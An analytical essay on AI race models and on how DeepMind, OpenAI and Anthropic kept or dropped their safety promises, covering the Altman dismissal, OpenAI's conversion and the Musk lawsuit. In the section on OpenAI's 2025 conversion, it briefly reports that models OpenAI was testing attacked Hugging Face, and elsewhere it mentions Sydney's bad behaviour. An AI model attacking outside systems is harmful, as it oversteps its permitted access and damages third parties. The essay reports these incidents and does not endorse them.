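Suppose there are *n* teams, and none knows how able any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won one time in *n* without the cut, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety, *s* = 1, if μ/(*en*) is more than 1. Adding a team lowers *s* because each team expects to win less often and so has less to lose by being careless.

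With μ set to 2, the formulas in the model give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No team knows any abilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in every column, but halving the hostility between teams lowers it by at least as much. Labs that began with a quarrel added a competitor and may also have added hostility, which would raise the risk further.

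Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. Extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Knowledge is dangerous in this model because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can speed up or pause at any moment, and disaster is possible only while the leader is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader advances to a certain point and then waits for the threshold to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger,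 either outcome is possible.

Waiting is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Knowing more about each other could help or hurt, probably depending on whether labs would use the knowledge to catch cheats or to work out how much safety work they can skip. Altman seems to expect the first, since TheWrap reports that he complained about the "fog of war" between labs and called for more transparency among competitors.

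*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives rough estimates of how extra labs affect the risk. In its model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. With *N* labs, each takes account of only 1/*N* of the danger its speed creates, and it has *N* − 1 rivals to win the market from. Both make it less willing to wait. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

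The model's risk levels mean little, because Gan fitted it to a 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The direction of the effect is more informative, and in the cases Gan calculated it holds even if each new lab brings its own separate source of danger. Individual labs may then race less hard than before, but there are more labs that could fail.

Gan's model also suggests that if a careful lab persuaded all its rivals to copy its safeguards, faster development would cancel part of the benefit. With three labs, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54% if each spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. But the labs would also raise the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%, because safer models would make them less afraid of moving fast.

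In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and still find that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. They add that "cautious public entry" can help in some environments. But a public lab presumably wouldn't depend on customers and investors, so this finding offers limited support for founding a private one.

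Competition doesn't always lead too many firms to enter too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, but rush when going first brings a large advantage. Most people in the industry seem to expect such an advantage.

### Developers who care more than their rivals

Most of these models treat the labs as identical, so they show the effect of adding one more ordinary lab. Founders like Amodei claim to be different. If a team in the 2013 race model insisted on full safety whatever the others did, its care would matter only if it won. It could win only if its ability to build the dangerous technology exceeded its rivals' by as much as they had cut their precautions.

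*To regulate or not* (2019) includes two kinds of developer. Safe ones pay for precautions, while unsafe ones skip them and move faster. But in the model, a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. That might fit a company whose product fails, but it leaves out the founders' main reason for entering, which is that someone else's mistake could kill them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes that reason central. In its model, two developers race for a winner-take-all prize, and both are ruined if the winner's system fails. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival therefore has an extra incentive to go first. That incentive equals *D* × (its own chance of deploying safely − its rival's), where *D* is the cost of the disaster.

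Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10 and a disaster would cost 100. If both developers have a 90% chance of deploying safely, neither gains by going first unless the system is worth more than about 11 (10 ÷ 0.9). But if one believes its own chance is 90% and its rival's is 80%, it expects going first in its rival's place to cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 (100 × 0.1). That covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a system that earned nothing. The worse it thinks the disaster would be, the more reason it has to go first. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap".

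If the developer is right about those percentages, though, this isn't much of a trap, because going first halves the chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%. It becomes a trap when both developers believe they are the safer one, or when the belief is wishful thinking. Musk, Altman and Amodei have each believed something like this about a rival, and they can't all have been right.

Tan also assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer holds back. That is the first premise of the founders' argument, so the model can't be evidence for it. The model also treats the pace of safety research as fixed, whatever the developers do.

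Founders' caution may also count for less than they expected once they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their decisions seemed to depend on their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, as well as their willingness to take risks. A two-person game is weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees, but it suggests that choosing cautious founders isn't enough.

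None of these models fairly tests the supporters' case, because they mostly leave out the largest benefit supporters claim, which is that a careful lab might discover a technique that makes its rivals' AI systems safer too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same rate however much research the firms do. In the 2013 model, a team's precautions protect the world only if that team wins. The models lay out in detail how another lab might do harm, but they can't show that the harm outweighs the benefit of its research.

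### Scaling laws and GPT-3

History gives some idea of how much safety-motivated people have sped up AI development. Their actions in each episode are fairly clear, but we can only guess what would have happened without them.

In January 2020, a group at OpenAI that included four future founders of Anthropic published the scaling laws. The same year, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Anyone who read both papers could learn that scaling up worked and roughly how much computing power further scaling would take.

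Hao names two people who pressed OpenAI's rivals to build larger models. After GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models.

On one reading, OpenAI's safety researchers brought the current AI race forward by years. Even Dean couldn't persuade Google's leaders until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for something so vaguely defined. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

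On the other reading, others would soon have had the idea anyway, because training on huge amounts of text was a natural thing to try once Google's researchers had introduced the design behind GPT-3. Dean's proposal shows that people outside OpenAI wanted to scale up after seeing GPT-3, but it doesn't show that they would have wanted to without it.

The first reading looks stronger for the early 2020s but is much less convincing for the long run. Chips kept getting cheaper, so a later developer would have needed less money to try the same thing, and less confidence that it would work.

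### Human feedback and ChatGPT

Training on human feedback (RLHF) is a harder case because its inventors intended it as safety research. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, says he worked on it at OpenAI so that researchers could try the simplest approach to alignment, see where it failed and move on to harder ones. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to start with judgments from real people instead of simulated ones. Irving's team applied the method to language models, which required building infrastructure for larger models. The team finished its first project in 2019. Others at OpenAI later turned the research into products, and the company used the method to train ChatGPT.

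People disagree about how much the method contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have done nearly as well by training the model on examples of good conversations instead. He attributes ChatGPT's success to the free, easy-to-use chat window and to the public not knowing how far language models had already come. One of his critics, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thinks human feedback was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots.

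Their evidence was thin. A few days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released a model trained with RLHF. Its predecessor had learned by imitating highly rated answers. One commenter who had tested the older model found ChatGPT much better at dialogue, but another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that OpenAI may also have changed the training data. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it looked commercially useless. Sydney would support the critic's case if Microsoft had built it without RLHF, but that was someone's guess.

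Christiano and the critic both estimated the acceleration. Christiano "wildly" guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought it forward by one to four weeks, while the critic said eight to sixteen. The critic started by guessing that ChatGPT added $10 billion to AI investment, out of a 2023 total of somewhere between $200 billion and $500 billion. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that two informed people who disagreed strongly about RLHF were only a few months apart.

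Another commenter argued that if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm, and that if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for speeding up AI development. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, so one has to compare how large the harm and the benefit were. That seems right, but it also means that a lab can't claim full credit for its safety research while dismissing its effect on the race on the grounds that somebody else would have raced anyway.

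Christiano also made two concessions that matter more than his figures. He had expected the harder alignment methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need, so researchers would have lost less than he thought by waiting for others to develop RLHF. He also thought safety-minded people's involvement in training large language models was a better argument against their influence than RLHF was. This suggests that the scaling described above is the most likely source of any harm they did.

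### Claude in 2022

Anthropic could have started the chatbot boom by releasing the first Claude in the spring of 2022, but it kept the model for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

On a favourable reading, Anthropic delayed the boom by about half a year and gave up a valuable lead to do it. This is the best example from the early race of a safety-motivated lab slowing things down to its own disadvantage. It is uncertain how much time this gained, because Anthropic was a small company that few people had heard of, and an early Claude might not have caused the same excitement.

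Anthropic may have delayed the AI boom for months by withholding its model, but rumours about its work may then have helped to start the boom. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. If the rumours caused the rush, Anthropic hurried its rival without releasing anything. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to launch, so we can't tell how much longer it would have waited without the rumours.

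Christiano thinks the public would have noticed how good language models had become by the time GPT-4 appeared, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If he is right, and if GPT-4 would have come out on the same day regardless, ChatGPT made the public notice at most fifteen weeks sooner. But OpenAI also made GPT-4, so this estimate covers only the effect of launching ChatGPT, and removing OpenAI from history would presumably change far more. People who say the labs sped things up by a few weeks and people who say a few years are often imagining different counterfactuals.

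The same critic worried more about the new competitors than about the lost weeks. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI divisions to build Gemini, and Meta put far more of its resources into the race. In most of the race models, this added competition would raise the danger even if AGI arrived no sooner.

### What anyone can estimate

The break-even calculation depends on the careful lab's chance of winning, how much safer it is than its rivals, and how much its arrival raises or lowers their risk. Outsiders can roughly estimate its chance of winning from its computing power, revenue and model performance. Its effect on the pace of AI is harder to estimate, but the episodes above at least give a range, from days for one researcher's work to years for the existence of OpenAI.

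Nobody can reliably estimate how much risk a given loss of time adds. Christiano argues that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were doing anything useful with the time. By the same reasoning, losing a week now would do more harm, since many more people are working on safety and they have dangerous models to study. So even if the founders were right that hurrying the early race did little damage, that would do little to justify hurrying it now.

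Rivals benefit from a careful lab to the extent that they use its research and copy its safeguards. Outsiders can trace some of this, but they can't say how many catastrophes a safeguard would prevent.

The founders' case depends most on the difference in safety between labs, which is also the hardest thing to estimate. No lab has yet built a system whose failure would be catastrophic, so there are no failure rates to compare. Outsiders have to judge labs by their conduct, including whether they kept their promises once doing so put them at a disadvantage.

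## What became of the promises made by DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind and OpenAI made their founding promises when neither had a product to sell, so they gave up little by making them. The labs and their owners have since rewritten or dropped most of those promises. They usually blame the price of computing power or the behaviour of rivals, and some of these explanations are good.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

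Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Metz and colleagues report that, as conditions of the sale, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Neither company has published the terms. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in 1843, The Economist's magazine, that a document called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement put the board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the founders had more than a statement of good intentions, because one party to a contract can't rewrite it alone.

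Google never named the board's members. Reporters have described one meeting, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX in August 2015. Musk attended, and four months later he helped launch a rival to DeepMind. No public record shows that the board met again or ever overruled anyone. A board that doesn't meet would have trouble knowing when DeepMind had built AGI, even if, as Google could argue, it had nothing to control until then.

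DeepMind's founders also tried to regain some independence. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. According to Olson, a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead. The founders had little leverage because DeepMind had lost about £477 million in 2019 and depended on Google's funding. Hassabis had told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, but he had given up that independence in exchange for Google's resources.

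The military condition lasted longer, at least in public. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged in its AI principles not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter, which TIME later obtained, asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. Google replied that its work complied with the principles. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from the principles.

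Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika wrote the explanation. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering its staff Gemini, Google DeepMind's model. Google openly changed its 2018 pledge. It also seems to have broken the 2014 condition, unless that condition had expired or covered only what the original DeepMind made. Outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract.

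### OpenAI's promise to share its work

OpenAI's 2015 announcement said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that created it, said only that it would seek to open-source technology for the public benefit "when applicable". *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), says that OpenAI's charter committed it to open source. But the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 said that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

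OpenAI first withheld a major model in February 2019, saying that people might use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages over nine months and published the full version after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It never published the finished GPT-3, which customers could use only through its own service. In March 2023 its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training data, citing competition and safety. That month Sutskever told The Verge that the original policy of openness had been wrong, because it would be unwise to give away very powerful AI.

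A lab that believes its models could be dangerous has a good reason not to publish them, as Sutskever foresaw in his January 2016 email. Competition is a different reason, and it applies even to details that pose no danger. In August 2025, OpenAI partly returned to openness by releasing two language models for anyone to download, its first since GPT-2. Overall, it changed this promise. OpenAI told the public in 2015 that its researchers would share their work, but only the founders and a few others heard that sharing everything was partly a way to recruit.

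### Freedom from financial return

OpenAI also said in 2015 that it would not need to generate a financial return. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations. By 2017 the founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk wrote to his co-founders that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that the lab needed billions a year.

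In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board would control the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had invested about $13 billion in total by 2023.

The capital explanation is partly convincing, since nobody has built a frontier model on donations. But OpenAI needed so much money because it meant to keep up with Google, which was the reason Altman gave for starting it. A smaller lab could have stayed a nonprofit and studied safety with the models it could afford. The founders had promised to be both at the frontier and free from commercial pressure, and they gave up that freedom when they found they couldn't do both. The cap was a serious attempt to limit the damage, since it would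 have stopped investors from owning most of the wealth that AGI might create.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo said he had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no details. OpenAI had designed its structure to give directors this power. Investors had no vote, and the company had warned them to regard their investment almost as a donation.

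Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many had a lot to lose, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. But the board had also told them almost nothing, and the employees complained in their letter that directors had said destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors may have been right, since the mission doesn't require OpenAI to survive. But that made no difference, because the directors couldn't build anything without the staff.

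Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's review. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. It attributed their decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety.

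More of the directors' case came out through Musk's lawsuit. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of it drew on material from Mira Murati, another executive, and he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. At the trial several witnesses said Altman lacked transparency, UNB reports, and Toner and McCauley repeated their concerns about his truthfulness.

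The directors didn't claim to be stopping a dangerous project, so the crisis doesn't show whether the board could have stopped one. But giving up a valuable model would threaten the same investors and employees, probably for longer. OpenAI legally kept its promise of nonprofit control, but three of the four directors who used that control lost their board seats.

### A fifth of the computing power

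In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would dedicate to this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. ("Compute" is the industry's word for computing power.)

The pledge covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, that share would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how anyone would measure the share or how much of it the team would get each year.

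Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. In theory those groups could still have used the promised amount by July 2027, but the company has published no accounts showing that they did.

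On the available evidence, OpenAI broke this promise. It is one of the clearest cases in the lab's history because the pledge specified a quantity, a purpose and a period. The likely explanation is that product teams wanted every chip the safety team used. Difficulty raising money can't explain the failure, since the pledge covered chips the company had already secured.

### Exit agreements

The public might have heard about the shortage sooner if people leaving OpenAI had been free to talk. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

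Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do this. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do, but other senior staff had signed letters to departing employees explicitly warning them that they could lose their equity. OpenAI dropped the terms within days and released most former employees from their promises of silence.

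OpenAI had never publicly promised to let former staff criticise it, so the agreements broke no particular pledge. They matter because employees are often the only people who can tell whether a lab has kept its promises. Paying for their silence also makes a lab's record look better than it is, and anyone judging OpenAI before May 2024 was relying on a record with some complaints missing.

### Safety teams and the mission statement

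OpenAI closed two more teams after Leike's. In October 2024 it disbanded the group that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. The group's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team, a group of six or seven people formed in 2024 to promote the mission inside and outside the company. OpenAI called this routine reorganisation. Each closure removed a group whose main job was to raise difficult questions, though the work may continue elsewhere and OpenAI still employs many safety researchers.

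OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission in its annual US nonprofit tax filings. In its filing for 2023, it said that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, omitting "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks. The shorter wording was already in the 2018 charter, which also discussed safety at length and promised that OpenAI would stop competing in some circumstances. OpenAI may have changed the filing to match the charter. The phrase about financial return had also been untrue for several years, so removing it made the filing more accurate. But OpenAI didn't have to remove "safely", and it had good reason to keep the word when it was suspected of neglecting safety.

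### The conversion of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have held a valuable stake but lost control of the company. Former employees, charities and several prominent researchers objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

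The company completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new corporation, while Microsoft received 27% and other investors and employees 47%, according to Murray and Andhov. The attorneys general could have gone to court, since they supervise charities' assets. They agreed not to oppose the conversion on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
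- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards, including halting the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the corporation's.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice before major changes to its governance.

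These conditions are more binding than OpenAI's own earlier promises because officials can enforce them, but they have gaps. When the conversion took effect, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the corporation's, so the same people would usually be supervising themselves. The committee's most explicit power is over releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were ones OpenAI was testing. California is now suing over that attack. The Foundation's power to dismiss directors resembles the power that failed in 2023. Murray and Andhov conclude that the Foundation formally controls the corporation, but that OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

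The conversion also removed the caps on profit. Altman explained in May 2025 that the caps had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Some invented numbers show what the nonprofit gave up. Suppose the capped claims of investors and employees came to $1 trillion in total. The table shows how much would be left for the nonprofit:

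| Total value to share out | With the caps | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | possibly nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary big company and much worse if OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy, which is the case the founders designed the caps for. The Foundation also received a right to extra shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover some of the loss. OpenAI has also moved further from its 2015 description of itself. In June 2026 it filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut* (2026).

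### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in federal court, alleging that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had funded with $38 million into a business that made them and their investors rich. His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, which left two claims for the jury. These were breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company broken up.

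Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) gives the fullest account of the trial evidence. When Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years in 2015, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman told Musk that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. By 2017 the founders were arguing about how to raise billions and whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of a for-profit company. When Musk resigned from the board, he wrote that he would support the nonprofit "in spirit".

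Brockman wrote in his private journal in November 2017 that if the founders told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and then became a for-profit company three months later, it would have been a lie. The court unsealed the journal in January 2026. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted it selectively and left out Musk's own demands for control. Brockman revealed during the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

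OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. In the company's view, the mission was to make AGI benefit humanity, and the nonprofit was one way to pursue it. They said Musk had given his money without conditions specific enough to create a charitable trust, had been willing to back a for-profit company if he could run it, and was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI. They also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was now worth roughly $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world.

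The strong evidence about Musk's motives doesn't refute the charge against OpenAI. If OpenAI owed its charitable duties to the public, Musk's own wish for a for-profit company in 2017 couldn't have released it from them. The size of the nonprofit's stake doesn't refute the charge either, because a charity founded to keep AI free from commercial pressure could become very rich and still have failed at its purpose.

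On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims were filed too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the finding at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She confirmed this in a written order two days later, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

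*Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the deadlines fell in August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he hadn't realised that OpenAI had broken its promise until late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But his waiting until 2024 to sue was harder to explain the more plainly the 2019 company had broken the promise.

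The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promises. Their form told them to skip those questions if Musk's claims were late, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) confirms that they answered only the questions about timing. In January, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had said that a jury must decide whether Altman promised Musk that OpenAI wouldn't become a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026), but no jury has done so. The trial also didn't examine whether the new structure made OpenAI less safe, because she repeatedly kept out evidence about AI safety. She called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company of his own.

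Musk said immediately that he would appeal, complaining that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". Because other claims in the case are still open, he first needed the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May. Mondaq's account, written after 10 August, says that she hadn't entered it and that he hadn't filed a notice of appeal. In late November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal, though some headlines have reported that he did. The appeal that xAI filed over the summer concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

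If Musk appeals, he will have to overturn a finding about what he knew and when. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, suggests this will be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. A law professor told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the unusual advisory jury might complicate matters, because its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. Even a successful appeal would probably decide only whether Musk sued in time.

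The rest of the case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft used exclusive deals to shut out rivals, and OpenAI has filed counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about Musk's remaining claims, given the fierce competition in AI. MLex (2026) reports that on 1 July she appointed another judge to mediate all the claims that have not reached final judgment. The parties could therefore still settle privately.

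Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. According to Fortune (2025), Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled in March 2025 that neither Musk nor Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, could sue over alleged self-dealing by the current directors, because neither was still involved in OpenAI. The attorneys general did not face this obstacle, but they chose to negotiate the terms of the conversion and so never asked a court whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

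## What became of the promises made by Anthropic

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI fail to keep early promises, and they wrote some of their own promises into Anthropic's charter. But the promise critics complain about most was never in a charter, and people still disagree about whether Anthropic made it.

### The promise not to push the frontier

Several people say Dario Amodei assured them that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier, meaning it wouldn't be first to release a model more capable than anything its rivals offered. The writer Gwern Branwen, who gave the most detailed account, spoke to Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best ones. It would wait for a competitor to release something stronger and then catch up, so that it stayed relevant without giving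 anyone a reason to hurry.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, seems to have heard a firmer commitment. People who read a comment of his before it disappeared say he believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who published a long critique of Anthropic in November 2025, says that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression. Branwen's account is first-hand, Moskovitz's is second-hand, and Singh's is hearsay because Samin doesn't name his sources for it.

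None of them has produced a written promise. Anthropic's 2023 essay was vaguer, saying that the company aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and must try hard to keep its safety research from speeding up dangerous products. The company's pitch to investors was quite different. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the pitch described a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This is compatible with Branwen's version, since a company can train the best model without selling it, but a company with that plan would probably struggle to raise billions of dollars.

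For a while Anthropic did roughly what Branwen expected. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model beat its peers on most of the common tests. Anthropic has claimed the lead for many later releases too.

Some Anthropic employees have said that holding back was a priority in practice but never an explicit commitment, though this too is second-hand, from someone who raised the matter with them at a social event. Anthropic broke a promise if Moskovitz understood correctly, but only changed a practice if these employees are right. Either way, people who were funding the company thought they had heard a promise, and Samin found no announcement that the policy had changed. One safety researcher who replied to Samin thought it was probably good for the world that Anthropic had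 pushed the frontier, but that its leaders had been either dishonest about whether they would do so or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

### Samin's other charges

Samin argues that Anthropic's leaders can't be trusted because they have repeatedly dropped commitments or told different people different things. His evidence varies a lot in quality.

| Charge | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
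| Amodei promised not to push the frontier | One first-hand account, one deleted comment, unnamed sources | Disputed |
| Anthropic's later models pushed it | Anthropic's own launch announcements | Documented |
| Some departing staff had to sign secret agreements not to criticise the company | A co-founder's admission and a former employee's account | Documented |
| Anthropic removed commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy without announcing it | Successive published versions | Documented |
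| Anthropic tried to kill California's SB 1047 | Its public letters, plus unnamed sources about its intentions | Disputed |
| Its representatives privately opposed compulsory safety frameworks in Europe | Unnamed sources | Hearsay |

Anthropic put the secret agreements in some severance deals, and they forbade people to mention that they had signed. They resemble the agreements that embarrassed OpenAI in May 2024, though OpenAI had gone further by threatening equity that people had already earned. In July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI risk, said publicly that he knew of such agreements at Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that using these terms routinely conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".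 Neel Nanda, a former employee, answered that his had been very explicit about secrecy.

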